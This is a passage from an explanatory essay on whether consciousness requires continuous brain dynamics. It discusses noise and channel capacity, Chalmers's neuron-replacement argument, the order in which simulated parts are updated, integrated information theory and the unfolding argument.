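Many people therefore think the extra power is physically impossible. All physical quantities fluctuate a little, and nothing can respond reliably to a difference much smaller than the fluctuations. So a quantity with a limited range has only finitely many values that a system can reliably tell apart, but the network needs infinitely many.

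Claude Shannon's formula for a noisy channel makes this precise:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

B is the bandwidth, the range of frequencies in the signal. S/N is the signal's power divided by the noise's power, and C is the greatest number of bits per second that can get through with as few errors as we like. With a bandwidth of 1,000 hertz and a ratio of 100, C is 1,000 × log₂ 101, or about 6,660 bits per second. Such a signal can carry about 2,000 independent values a second, so each value carries about 3.3 bits, as if it had ten distinguishable levels. Making the signal a hundred times more powerful only doubles the capacity. Sending the endless digits of h in a finite time would require infinite power or no noise at all.

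Copeland reports that David Chalmers used the same reasoning about simulation in 1996. If noise hides any detail finer than one part in 10¹⁰, a computer that tracks the system to one part in 10²⁰ can match whatever the system does reliably. That precision takes about 67 binary digits for each quantity.

Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that even a tiny amount of noise reduces analog networks of this general kind to finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states. Finite automata are less powerful than Turing machines, which have unlimited tape, but a laptop is also a finite automaton because its memory is limited. Schonbein concludes that continuous systems with extra power are logically possible, but that noise gives us good reason to doubt that brains are among them.

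Eliasmith applies the argument to the timing of spikes. If a neuron fires ten times a second and other cells can distinguish its spike times to within ten microseconds, each spike can carry up to 14.7 bits. If they can distinguish them only to within five milliseconds, each spike can carry fewer than six bits. If the exact time mattered, each spike would carry infinitely many bits, but Eliasmith cites recordings in which measuring spike times more finely than 0.4 milliseconds didn't help recover the signal. He concludes that the brain is discrete in time at a scale of about a millisecond.

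Copeland has two replies to Chalmers. The first is that Siegelmann and Sontag's networks need only limited precision to compute more than a Turing machine can. But the precision they need grows with the length of the computation, as the network reads more digits from q, so a fixed amount of noise would still stop them. The second is that precision might always be finite without having a fixed limit. There might then be a program that simulates the system at each level of noise, but no general method for finding the program for the next level. This is a real gap in Chalmers's argument, but it matters only if a system's noise can fall without limit, and nobody has suggested how that could happen in a warm brain.

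The probabilities in a noisy process could also encode an uncomputable number h. If a coin landed heads with probability h, anyone could estimate h by tossing it many times. But getting twenty binary digits right would take hundreds of billions of tosses, and the coin's bias would have to stay constant to about one part in a million. So this doesn't seem much use to a brain either.

### Noise doesn't make a process discrete

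A defender of continuity can accept all this and still reject Eliasmith's conclusion. Noise limits how much information one part of a system can get from another, but it doesn't follow that either part changes in discrete steps. Eliasmith compares a neuron to someone reading a slide rule, who can pick up only a limited number of bits, but the slide still moves continuously.

A continuous signal with ten distinguishable levels doesn't have ten discrete states, because nothing in the system pulls the voltage towards ten particular values, as a digital gate pulls it towards two. We could draw the boundaries between the levels anywhere. So finite capacity isn't enough to make the brain discrete in the way a computer is.

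The noise argument therefore defeats the claim that continuity gives brains extra computing power, but not Fekete and Edelman's claim, which is about the structure of the brain's paths. It does make awkward any version of their view in which experience depends on details finer than the noise, because experience would then constantly change at random, and nobody could reliably notice or report the changes.

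### Does consciousness depend on anything uncomputable?

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith argue that an artificial intelligence equal to a human being is mathematically impossible. They think the only way to build one would be to emulate the human nervous system in software, which would require a mathematical model that predicts what the nervous system does. They believe such models are impossible for systems as complex as the brain, and they compare the project to building a perpetual motion machine. The second edition keeps this core argument (Landgrebe and Smith 2025).

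They also describe conscious processes as "emanations" from complex systems. According to Campero and colleagues, they hold that consciousness depends on chaotic coupling between brain, body and environment. Computers can at best approximate this coupling, and engineers design them to suppress chaos.

But a chaotic system can still be computable. The doubling rule in the last section is chaotic, and anyone can follow it with pencil and paper. Landgrebe and Smith add that complex systems keep gaining and losing parts, which makes it hard to write equations for them. That is a good reason to expect poor predictions, but a program that behaves as the system does could exist even if nobody knows how to write it. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, similarly objects that Landgrebe and Smith show only a practical impossibility with current mathematics.

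Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, grants that we may never be able to predict a particular brain, but argues that a computer might fail to predict a particular person's hard choices and still have human-level intelligence. Similarly, a climate simulation can produce a typical hurricane without predicting a real one's path.

Simon's reply is about intelligence, and it may work less well for consciousness. He mentions a possible loophole, that the right algorithm might be enough only if it runs on something like analog hardware, and says this is more compelling for consciousness than for intelligence. But the loophole requires only that the hardware matter, not that it do anything uncomputable.

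An argument from uncomputability needs two further premises, that brains do something no digital computer can do and that experience depends on it. Campero and colleagues say that both are still open.

The first premise would be very hard to establish by observation, because a program could reproduce any finite record of what a brain does by storing it as a list. So we would need to find a well-supported physical theory that implies brains are uncomputable, and show that noise doesn't eliminate the effect.

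Roger Penrose, building on John Lucas, argues from mathematics that human minds can do something discrete machines cannot. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove certain true sentences. Penrose argues that people can see that such sentences are true, so human understanding can't be a formal system of this kind. Simon doubts that we can always see this, and he is probably right, since we would have to know that the system is consistent. In any case, Penrose attributes the extra power to the collapse of the wave function in quantum physics, so his argument would give little support to the idea that continuous voltages provide it.

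The second premise has even less support. Having a headache doesn't seem to involve solving a problem that no computer can solve. Copeland's charge-comparing machine would do something no computer can, but we have no reason to think it would feel anything. We can't tell by introspection what our experiences depend on, but that doesn't give us a reason to think they depend on uncomputable processes.

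If both premises were true, no digital machine could be conscious. But an engineer who understood how brains get their extra power might be able to build an analog machine that used it too.

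## If a simulation can be made as close as we like, must it be conscious?

Suppose a computer simulates a conscious person's brain with a time step of a tenth of a millisecond. A second computer uses a step ten times shorter, a third uses one ten times shorter again, and so on without end. If the computers also calculate with enough digits, the later ones follow the brain's equations as closely as we like over any fixed period.

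According to the limit argument, if none of these machines is conscious, experience depends on a difference that no instrument could find, because for any instrument, some machine in the series differs from the brain by less than the instrument can measure. If only some are conscious, something must determine the step length at which experience begins, and it is hard to see why that should be 0.003 milliseconds instead of 0.004. Any conscious machine in the series would also refute the claim that experience needs continuity, so a defender of that claim has to say that none of them is conscious.

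David Chalmers comes close to answering yes in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2011). He says that a discrete simulation would do what the brain might have done if its noise had been slightly different, and that this is all a defender of artificial intelligence needs.

That passage is about thinking and behaviour, so someone could accept all of it and still say that the simulations feel nothing. Chalmers has a separate argument about experience.

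### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

*Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) describes a thought experiment in which surgeons replace one of a person's neurons with a silicon chip. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience.) The chip receives the same electrical and chemical signals as the neuron did, computes digitally and sends out what the neuron would have sent. The surgeons then replace a neighbouring neuron, wire the two chips together, and continue until no neurons are left. Chalmers calls the final system Robot.

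Suppose Robot has no experience, though the person it started from had a headache and saw bright red and yellow uniforms at a basketball game. Then experience either vanished when a single cell was replaced or faded over many replacements. If it vanished with a single cell, a surgeon could switch a whole field of experience on and off by swapping that cell with its replacement. Chalmers thinks this would take "brute discontinuities" in the laws of nature, unlike any we know.

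If experience faded as chips replaced neurons, someone halfway through the replacement, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would perhaps see dull pink where the original person saw bright red, and feel only a twinge of the headache. But because the chips do everything the neurons did, Joe would still talk about the bright uniforms and complain about his head. He would be conscious, rational and attentive, yet wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers finds it more plausible that nothing fades and that Robot, whose neurons have all been replaced, is conscious too. He offers the argument as a reason to believe this, not as proof.

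If the chips run on a clock that ticks every hundredth of a millisecond, this series connects the brain to a clocked machine. The limit argument doesn't, because its machines never turn into the brain, however short their steps. Anyone who thinks consciousness requires continuous dynamics then has to say what it is like to have a brain that is half continuous and half clocked.

The argument assumes that each chip does exactly what its neuron did, but a clocked chip's spikes can come up to a hundredth of a millisecond late. Chalmers claims only that systems with the same functional organisation (the same pattern of causes and effects among their parts) have the same experiences. If silicon couldn't do a neuron's job, he says, his principle would not apply to silicon. A defender of continuity could reply that exact timing is part of the organisation, so clocked chips don't preserve it. But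 a neuron's own spike times vary by about a millisecond when it repeats a response, a hundred times the chip's delay. If a shift as small as the chip's changed the organisation in a way that mattered, an ordinary brain's organisation would be changing all the time.

Chalmers also assumes that a rational, attentive person can't be badly wrong about their own experience. Some blind people deny that they are blind, but Chalmers answers that their reasoning is impaired while Joe's isn't. Ned Block objects that Joe's introspection is plainly misfiring, and that calling him healthy because he has the right organisation begs the question. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, challenges the same assumption in Chalmers's companion argument, where a switch flips someone between a neural circuit and a silicon one. He thinks introspection could miss a real change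 in experience.

The chips must also keep pace with the neurons around them. A simulation that takes an hour for each second of brain activity couldn't replace part of a living brain. Chalmers admits that his companion argument leaves open whether speed affects experience, though he thinks it would be arbitrary if speed mattered when nothing else did.

### Thresholds and blurred edges

*Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, by Sebastián and Martínez (2024), challenges the claim that a sudden loss of experience would need a brute law. Suppose the vividness of someone's experience, H, obeys

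dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

where L depends on how many neurons are active. While L is slightly above −0.25, H can settle at about 0.71. Once L is slightly below −0.25, H can settle only at 0. A tiny change in L therefore removes the experience, though the equation is perfectly smooth.

In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2025) replies that nobody has given a reason to think vividness obeys such an equation. He adds that H passes through every value on its way down to 0, so the equation leads to fading after all.

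Time steps do have thresholds of this kind. For example, the simulated population in an earlier section oscillated when the step was too long, but that change is visible in the numbers. If a coarse simulation of a brain isn't conscious because its activity goes wrong in a similar way, that is no reason to deny that finer simulations, whose activity is right, are conscious.

Mogensen tries to escape Chalmers's dilemma by supposing that an experience is a certain pattern of activity across the whole brain, as water is H₂O. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity. Halfway through the replacement, there is no fact about whether Joe has the original vivid experience, and he definitely doesn't have a duller one. So nobody in the series is definitely conscious and wrong about what the experience is like. Mogensen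 compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers replace with gold, bit by bit. At some stage it is unclear whether there is still a bronze of Aristotle, but it never becomes a bronze of anyone else.

Some philosophers think that even vague words have exact boundaries that we can't discover. Mogensen offers them another comparison. Suppose someone keeps writing "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks", pressing more lightly each time. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay just as bright, until there is no longer a sentence on the page to describe them. Experience could likewise stay vivid while its vehicle decays, and then stop.

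Both comparisons work only if the whole pattern carries the experience. Otherwise, someone whose visual neurons alone were replaced would hear the crowd but see nothing, and wouldn't notice. Mogensen accepts and defends this commitment.

A defender of continuity could say that, in a brain that is part neuron and part clocked chip, it is vague how much must change continuously for the whole to count as continuous. That reply doesn't help with the time step, because a machine with a step of a billionth of a second is as definitely discrete as one with a step of a second. The defender still has to hold that every machine in the limit argument lacks experience, however short its steps.

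### What closeness doesn't guarantee

That position is at least consistent, because a series of things can get closer and closer to something without ever sharing one of its properties. Draw a square with sides of length 1 and a diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. Then draw a staircase between the same corners that goes up, across, up, across, and never dips below the diagonal. With more steps, the staircase gets closer to the diagonal:

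| Steps | Greatest distance from the diagonal | Area under the line | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.707 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.071 | 0.55 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.0007 | 0.5005 | 2 |
| The diagonal itself | 0 | 0.5 | 1.414 |

As the steps shrink, the staircase's position and the area under it approach those of the diagonal. Its length doesn't, because the vertical parts always add up to 1 and so do the horizontal parts. Length depends on direction, and no part of any staircase runs at 45 degrees.

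A simulated voltage behaves much like the staircase. Suppose a neuron's voltage rises steadily by 10 millivolts in five milliseconds, a rate of 2 millivolts per millisecond. A simulation with a step of a hundredth of a millisecond raises its stored value by 0.02 millivolts 500 times, and the value doesn't change between updates. Shorter steps bring the stored value closer to the neuron's voltage at every moment, but its rate of change between updates is still zero, not 2 millivolts per millisecond.

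Norton (2012) discusses the same problem in the philosophy of science. *Approximation and Idealization* distinguishes the value a property approaches along a series of systems from the value it has in the system the series approaches. If we cut a sphere of radius 1 in half and insert a longer and longer cylinder between the halves, the ratio of surface area to volume approaches 2, which is also the ratio for an infinitely long cylinder. If we instead stretch the sphere into a longer and longer ellipsoid, it approaches the same infinite cylinder, but its ratio approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36, because an ellipsoid tapers along its whole length however long it is. Some series approach no system at all. A growing sphere's ratio approaches 0, but no sphere is infinitely large.

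The limit argument works only if experience behaves like the ratio for the stretched capsule. If it behaves like the ratio for the ellipsoid, every simulation could lack experience even though the brain has it. The brain is also not the last machine in the series, since no computer has a time step of zero.

One reason to think consciousness is like position, not length, is that nothing in a brain could respond to the difference between a smooth voltage and a finely stepped one. Dividers set to a tenth and walked along the staircase with 1,000 steps give a length of about 1.41, because only an instrument finer than the steps can detect the extra length. Neurons are coarse instruments too, since a membrane takes many milliseconds to respond fully to a current. A cell that received the stepped voltage would do almost exactly what it does with the smooth one, and so would the cells that move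 the person's mouth. If experience depended on the smoothness itself, people would be right to say that they have experiences, but they would say the same if the voltage were stepped and they had none. This is possible, but it makes our knowledge of our own minds look like luck.

For a functionalist, even a perfect match to one path through the brain's possible states isn't enough either. In *Does neural computation feel like something?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) simulated a visual system with two input nodes and five neurons, and recorded every neuron's voltage while a green light was on. They then replayed the recording with a simulated voltage clamp, a device that injects current whenever a neuron strays from its recorded voltage. When they showed the green light again during the replay, the clamp had nothing to correct, and the neurons behaved exactly as before. But a red light would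 also have produced the green response during the replay, because the clamp would have forced the neurons to their recorded voltages.

The activity was the same, but the system could no longer respond in other ways. Gidon and colleagues consider this a paradox for functionalists, who have to say that a device that did nothing could change or remove an experience. Chalmers would accept some of this, since in his view a system carries out a computation only if it would also have made the right transitions from other states and inputs. Functionalists who agree with him should require the simulations to approach what the brain would have done in other circumstances, as well as what it did. A simulation in small steps can meet this requirement because, unlike a recording, it calculates a response to whatever input it receives.

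### Simulated storms

The philosopher John Searle wrote in 1980 that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to "leave us all drenched". Bishop and Nasuto quote this remark in defending Lerchner's view that computation can't produce experience. A simulation models a storm's states but doesn't instantiate a storm, which would mean being one. Shorter time steps would therefore improve the forecasts without making anything wet.

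Harnad (2012) points out in *The Causal Topography of Cognition* that a simulated furnace can heat only a simulated house. He thinks we are tempted to treat minds differently only because thinking, unlike heating, is invisible to everyone except the thinker.

The comparison shows that accuracy alone never turns a model into the thing it models. It leaves open whether a simulated mind is a mind, because some simulations are also real instances of what they simulate. A calculator that imitates a person adding 2 and 3 has added them, and a simulated game of chess is a game of chess.

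Chalmers tells the cases apart by asking which properties would remain if a system's materials, size and location changed but the pattern of causes and effects among its parts stayed the same. An aeroplane on the ground could keep its pattern, but it wouldn't be flying. If metal parts replaced the parts of a stomach one by one, the pattern could stay the same, but digestion would stop at some point. Storms depend on air and water in the same way. Chalmers thinks that mental properties would remain, and he uses the replacement argument to include experience among them. The storm comparison can refute that argument only if we assume that experience depends on materials, as wetness does. A functionalist who dismisses the comparison is assuming that experience depends only on the pattern, as addition does.

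Neither assumption has much to do with continuity. An analog computer that models a storm with smoothly changing voltages gets no one wet, but a sprinkler with a digital valve that opens and shuts in steps does. Someone who relies on Searle's remark should say that the right physical powers matter, and smoothness alone doesn't provide them. The remark also applies less easily to Joe than to a computer on a desk. Joe's chips receive real neurotransmitters, drive real neurons and move a real body, so they are closer to a machine that blows air and sprays water than to a simulated storm.

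### Can anyone test it?

Klatzmann and Doerig ask what evidence could show that consciousness needs biology, with continuous dynamics as one of their main examples. They sort views by whether the biological feature in question lets brains process information in ways other systems can't.

Suppose that a simulation could be as close as we like and still not be conscious. Then replacing a part of someone's brain that is crucial for consciousness with a digital chip could end their experience, even though they would pass every test and insist that nothing had changed. Experiments on consciousness ultimately depend on what people report or do, so none could detect the loss. Klatzmann and Doerig say that the supposition could be true, but that no scientific evidence could ever support it.

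Klatzmann and Doerig think real cases are getting closer. Researchers have put electrodes into the visual cortex of a blind patient, who then reported simple visual experiences. According to Klatzmann and Doerig, someone who thinks biology matters in itself could never be sure that the reports were true. That seems too strong, because the electrodes only stimulate living neurons, which still have continuous dynamics. The doubt would be more natural if chips had replaced the cortex.

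If continuity does give brains a special ability, those who think consciousness depends on continuity have to name that ability and show that it differs between conscious and unconscious processing, for instance between dreaming and dreamless sleep, or between a word someone sees and one they miss. Continuity by itself fails this test, since voltages change continuously in both. The ability would have to be something that continuity makes possible, such as a certain kind of chaotic activity. Klatzmann and Doerig imagine a theory on which someone is conscious only while the brain's activity is in the right region of its chaotic attractor. Researchers could test this theory, but they would also have to show that a digital machine can't reach that region, and a machine that reproduces the attractor presumably can.

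Klatzmann and Doerig draw an analogy with climate. The atmosphere is chaotic, yet simulations reproduce the size and speed of hurricanes, how they form and the calm eye at the centre. If chaos isn't an obstacle there, they ask, why should it be crucial for consciousness? They deliberately leave aside whether a simulated hurricane is wet. That is reasonable when the question is what a brain can do, but someone who thinks experience resembles wetness will say they have left out the part that matters. Anyone who makes that objection returns to the untestable view.

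Neither side can test its view here. If the patient with the chip would say "I'm still conscious" whether or not experience had gone, the report doesn't show which is true. Chalmers admits that an actual replacement would not prove his view, though he thinks the evidence would be hard to dispute. Functionalists can reply that we already trust other people's reports and need a reason to stop, which is a sensible default but doesn't test whether the patient is conscious.

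A claim can also be true when nobody can check it directly. Cosmologists believe in galaxies too far away for anyone ever to see, because a theory that has passed tests on nearer galaxies implies that they exist. The claim that consciousness requires continuous change could gain support in the same way, from a theory of consciousness that succeeds with human brains and implies that clocked machines lack experience. But the same results would also fit an otherwise identical theory that accepted very fine steps as well as continuous change. We would need a further reason to prefer the theory that requires strict continuity, such as its being much simpler or explaining more.

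Mogensen's comparison with water suggests another kind of support, the claim that experience is identical to a certain kind of continuous process. Chemists had evidence for identifying water with H₂O because liquids with other compositions behave differently. But the finely stepped machine is supposed to behave just like the brain, so that kind of evidence isn't available for the claim about experience.

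That leaves arguments about what experience and computation are, such as Bishop and Nasuto's case that computation depends on how someone describes a system. Their argument doesn't rely on reports, and if it is right, no program is conscious merely because it is a program, however short its steps. But Bishop and Nasuto base experience on metabolism and self-organisation, and Lerchner's version of the argument also covers analog chips, so neither makes continuity the deciding factor. A defender of continuity needs to show that the nature of experience requires smooth change in particular. The obvious argument is that experience itself passes through every intermediate state, but nobody can establish that by introspection.

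## Does it matter that a clock updates the parts together or in turn?

Shortening the time step brings a simulation closer to a continuous system, but a programmer also has to choose whether the parts update together or one after another within each step. That choice can alter the result even when the length of the step stays the same.

### Two units that copy each other

Suppose unit A copies unit B, and unit B copies unit A. At the start A is 1 and B is 0. If both copy at the same tick, A becomes 0 and B becomes 1, and they swap again at every later tick. If A copies first, it becomes 0, B then copies that 0, and the pair stays at (0,0). If B copies first, the pair stays at (1,1).

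In continuous time, each unit can have any value and drifts towards the other:

dA/dt = B − A  
dB/dt = A − B

The sum of the two stays at 1 and the gap between them shrinks as e^(−2t), so both approach one half. Euler's method simulates this in steps, moving each unit a fraction h of the way towards the other at every step. When h = 1, each unit copies the other.

| Updating | h = 1 | h = 0.1 | h = 0.01 |
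|---|---|---|---|
| Together | swap for ever | both approach 0.5 | both approach 0.5 |
| In turn, A first | both 0 | both approach 0.474 | both approach 0.497 |
| In turn, B first | both 1 | both approach 0.526 | both approach 0.503 |

Short steps make the order matter less. Long steps give wrong answers under either method, but the answers are wrong in different ways.

Units that can only be 0 or 1 can't move a tenth of the way, but they can run without a clock if each copies the other at random moments. Whichever moves first decides the outcome, so half the runs end at (0,0) and half at (1,1). Averaged over many runs, A follows exactly the curve in the equations and approaches one half. The pair swaps for ever only if something, such as a clock, makes both units move at the same moment every time.

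### A pattern that needed a clock

In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May published a simulation of how cooperation might survive among selfish players. Each square of a grid holds a player who either cooperates or defects with its eight neighbours and with itself. A cooperator scores 1 for every cooperator it meets, a defector scores b, and meeting a defector scores nothing. Each square then adopts the strategy of the highest scorer among its occupant and the eight neighbours. With b between 1.8 and 2, cooperators and defectors coexisted in patterns that kept shifting.

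Nowak and May updated all the squares at once. With b = 1.9, a lone defector among cooperators scores 8 × 1.9 = 15.2, so all eight neighbours defect at the next step, making a three-by-three block of defectors. The corner defectors each have five cooperating neighbours and score 9.5, while no cooperator can score more than 9, so the block grows to five by five. Then the middle square on each side returns to cooperation, because the defectors nearby score 5.7 and the cooperators facing them score 6. Repeating the updates produces an intricate symmetrical pattern.

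The symmetry depends on every square using scores from the same moment. In 1993 Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance reran the game with b = 1.9 but updated the squares one at a time, and the defectors took over the whole grid. Huberman and Glance argued that real populations have no global clock, so the published pattern came from the way the computer handled time.

Nowak, May and Sebastian Bonhoeffer replied in 1994 that their main conclusion didn't depend on simultaneous updating, because with smaller values of b, cooperators also survived when the squares changed one at a time. Both sides seem to be right. The designs need simultaneous updating, but cooperators and defectors can coexist without it, at least for some values of b.

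The same caution applies to simulated brains. Neurons have no common clock, so a simulation that updates them all together could produce rhythms that the brain doesn't have. Digital computers can avoid this problem. Huberman and Glance used one, and a programmer can update simulated neurons in random order, or work out when each one will fire and handle the spikes in that order.

### How one processor imitates many units

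A single processor can also update units "together" while working on one at a time. It keeps two tables, one for the present state and one for the next. For the copying pair, it does this:

1. Read B's present value, 0, and write it in the second table as A's next value.
2. Read A's present value, which is still 1 in the first table, and write it as B's next value.
3. Make the second table the present one.

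The result is (0,1), as if two circuits had copied each other on the same tick. Without the second table, the processor would overwrite A before B had read it, and the pair would stay at (0,0).

The method works for any number of units. If each update takes a nanosecond, a million units take a millisecond. At the end of each round, the table holds exactly what a million separate circuits would hold. If consciousness depends only on the sequence of complete states, it therefore makes no difference whether the units are updated in parallel. Campero and colleagues treat a requirement for parallel or synchronous processing much as they treat the "physical time" objection. Such a requirement violates the letter of computational functionalism but arguably not the spirit.

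### Parts that are never active together

Bennett (2026) argues in *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time* that whether a machine updates its parts together or in turn may determine whether it can be conscious. Someone who sees a red ball and hears it bounce has the colour and the sound together, in one experience. Suppose the experience has two physical ingredients, p and q, each either present or absent at any step. If both are present at the same step, then each is present at some step, but the reverse doesn't follow. If p is present only at step 1 and q only at step 2, both occur, but never together.

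Bennett states two rival principles. According to StrongSync, a moment of experience requires at least one step at which all its ingredients are present. According to WeakSync, they can occur at different steps within a short window. He defines a machine's concurrency capacity as the largest number of parts that can be active at one step. If StrongSync is true, a machine with a capacity of 1 can't have any experience that needs two or more parts active at once. A faster processor or a shorter time step wouldn't help, because neither raises the capacity.

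The proof is sound, so the dispute is over StrongSync, which Bennett supports with evidence from the brain. In experiments where a second image can hide a first one from awareness, distant parts of the cortex were more closely in phase when people saw the first image than when they missed it, even though local activity was similar. In deep sleep, a magnetic pulse to the head produces a strong response that stays local. Bennett accepts that these findings don't prove StrongSync, but he thinks they make WeakSync less plausible and adopts StrongSync as a working hypothesis.

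The evidence is too coarse to decide between StrongSync and WeakSync. The rhythms in the first experiment repeat about forty times a second, so one cycle lasts about 25 milliseconds, and two areas a millisecond apart would still be nearly in phase. Bennett counts a new step whenever anything changes, and a brain changes in many ways within a millisecond, so his steps are much shorter than the experiment can distinguish. Coordination to within a few milliseconds fits StrongSync, but it also fits WeakSync with a short window.

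Another objection starts from a result in Bennett's paper that if every ingredient, once it appears, stays until the end of the window, then all of them are present together at the end. A computer's memory works like this. After the processor works out A's next value, that value stays in the second table while the processor works on B, and both are there when the round finishes. Bennett's measure of capacity counts only active parts, so he could answer that a stored number isn't contributing anything. But neurons also depend on things that linger, since the voltage shift from one incoming spike can still be there when the next arrives. If that voltage counts as present, it isn't obvious why a stored number shouldn't.

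Bennett can reply that the lingering voltage keeps affecting the membrane, whereas the stored number affects nothing until the processor reads it. He also says that a conscious system's ingredients must act on one another while they are present together. That requirement is more interesting than simultaneity, and lamps that happen to light up at the same instant wouldn't meet it.

Bennett acknowledges that no real machine is perfectly sequential. A processor that changes a 64-bit number changes up to 64 memory cells on one tick, and the graphics chips that run most AI systems do thousands of calculations at once. The open question is how much concurrency an experience would need, and in which parts of the machine. Bennett proposes comparing a machine that updates many parts on a global tick with one that updates them in turn. Under StrongSync, the machine with the global tick is the better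 candidate for consciousness. But he intends the two machines to behave and report identically, so the comparison could show how their hardware differs but not whether their experiences differ.

Bennett (2026), in *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness*, a follow-up that has not been peer reviewed, adds a limit on size. If the ingredients must be present at one instant and influence one another within a time θ, the system's diameter D can't be more than κvθ, where v is the speed of the influence and κ is a constant. If κ is 1, signals travel at 10 metres a second and θ is a tenth of a second, D is at most a metre. Signals in electronics travel at more than 100,000 kilometres a second, so the same θ would allow a machine larger than any data centre. The limit therefore hardly constrains computers, though it is a problem for claims that ant colonies or galaxies are conscious.

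### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory's central requirement for consciousness is that a system's parts influence one another. According to *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025), the theory starts from features that every experience has, such as being a single whole, and looks for physical systems with matching features. It describes a system as a set of on/off units, with a table of the probabilities of going from each state to every other. To test whether the system is a whole, we cut the connections between its parts and see how much this changes the causes and effects that the system has on itself. If some cut changes nothing, the system is several systems. Otherwise, φ is the size of the change from the least damaging cut. A set of units whose φ is higher than that of any overlapping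 set is called a complex, and according to the theory only complexes are conscious. Another number, Φ, measures how much consciousness a complex has.

The copying pair shows how the order of updating can matter to a theory of this kind. These are the changes over one round, with A's value written first:

| Before | Updated together | Updated in turn, A first |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 01 | 10 | 11 |
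| 10 | 01 | 00 |
| 11 | 11 | 11 |

When the units update together, each one's next value depends on the other's old value, so any cut between them makes a difference. When A goes first, it copies B's old value and B then copies A's new one, so both end up with B's old value. A's old value affects nothing, so we could cut the connection from A to B without changing any row. Described one round at a time, the pair is a whole only when the units update together, though they follow the same copying rules in both cases.

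A computer with two tables gets the right sequence of states, but according to integrated information theory that isn't enough to reproduce the consciousness of what it simulates. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) compares a small network of on/off units with a basic computer that simulates it. The network has four units that influence one another, and by the theory's measure they form a single complex. The computer has more than a hundred units of the same kind, including a clock, program memory and data registers. It reproduces everything the network does, but by that measure it breaks up into small complexes that together have far less consciousness than the network.

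The reason is the computer's wiring. The clock drives the rest of the computer, but nothing in the computer drives it. The program memory likewise affects the calculation but isn't affected by it. Parts connected in only one direction can't form a whole, because there is always a way to cut between them that loses nothing. Only small loops remain, such as a memory cell that maintains its own value.

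Loading a different program changes the network the machine simulates but not its wiring. Findlay and colleagues conclude that the result doesn't depend on what the computer simulates, and that a computer might even simulate the neurons of a human brain without having the person's experience. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) had already pointed out that, if the theory is right, a digitally simulated brain would not be conscious and functionalism about consciousness is false.

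The four-unit network also changes in clocked steps, with all its units updating together, yet the theory gives it the higher score, so the steps aren't the reason for this verdict. A digital chip with a separate circuit for each simulated neuron might score well too.

### Is the simulated network really in the computer?

Chalmers takes the opposite view of the same kind of machine. In his 1996 book *The Conscious Mind*, he imagines an ordinary computer that simulates his brain neuron by neuron. Each neuron has its own memory location, and he says the voltages at those locations affect one another in the same pattern as the neurons do. He thinks the pattern would produce experience in the computer, as it does in the brain.

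In ordinary computers, which follow a design named after John von Neumann, one memory location never acts on another directly. The question for Chalmers is whether influence that always passes through a shared processor can preserve the brain's pattern of causes. In one respect it does, because if the first table had held a different value for A, the second table would have held a different value for B. The same kind of dependence holds for every simulated connection.

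Integrated information theory can also consider larger units, each made of several small ones and updating only after several ticks. But a computer simulating four units doesn't count as four large units that update once per completed round. As Marshall and colleagues explain, a group of parts counts as one unit only if the group itself has the required kind of causal power. The parts that simulate one unit don't meet this condition, because they are a few memory cells, some lines of the program and a turn on the processor, which also serves all the other units.

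The two views therefore agree about the machine's behaviour and about which values depend on which, but disagree about whether those dependencies must hold between separate physical parts. Chalmers can say that sharing a processor is an engineering convenience, like sending all of a town's calls through one telephone exchange. A supporter of integrated information theory can reply that the shared processor is what exists in that case, rather than the separate parts it simulates. It is hard to think of an experiment that would settle this.

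Some functionalists also consider a machine's internal workings. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) requires a system to have states that belong to it intrinsically and that respond to interventions as the brain's do. This requirement excludes a lookup table that only lists the right outputs. Whether a stored-program computer qualifies depends on how its hardware and program are organised.

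### Taking the loops out

A well-known objection to integrated information theory is that circuits with loops can behave exactly like circuits without them. Suppose a lamp switches on or off each time someone presses a button. The obvious circuit stores the lamp's state and feeds it back, so that each press reverses it. For a run of three ticks, a chain of gates can do the same job without a loop. The first gate computes the lamp's state after the first tick, the second combines that state with the second tick's button signal, and the third combines the result with the third tick's signal. Longer runs need longer chains, but signals still only move forward.

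In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues generalised this into the unfolding argument. Any network with feedback has a counterpart without feedback that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Integrated information theory assigns consciousness to the first and none to the second, even though both would report and do the same things. If we trust the reports, the theory is wrong about one of the networks, and if we don't, it is unclear how any experiment could support it.

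Unfolded networks usually need many more parts, so a defender could say the comparison isn't fair. Hanson and Walker (2020), in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, remove this difference by designing two circuits for a tollbooth that lifts its barrier after receiving eight quarters. Both circuits use three bits to track eight states, which follow one another in the same order. At this level, the circuits differ only in which bit pattern stands for which state.

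Ordinary binary counting shows how the choice of labels can remove feedback between the bits. As the count goes 000, 001, 010, 011 and so on, the last bit flips every time, whatever the values of the other bits. The middle bit flips when the last bit is 1, and the first bit flips when both the others are 1, so influence runs only from right to left. Labelling the same eight states 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101 and 100 instead creates feedback, because the next value of the last bit then depends on the other two, and theirs depend on it. With either labelling, the barrier lifts after the eighth coin.

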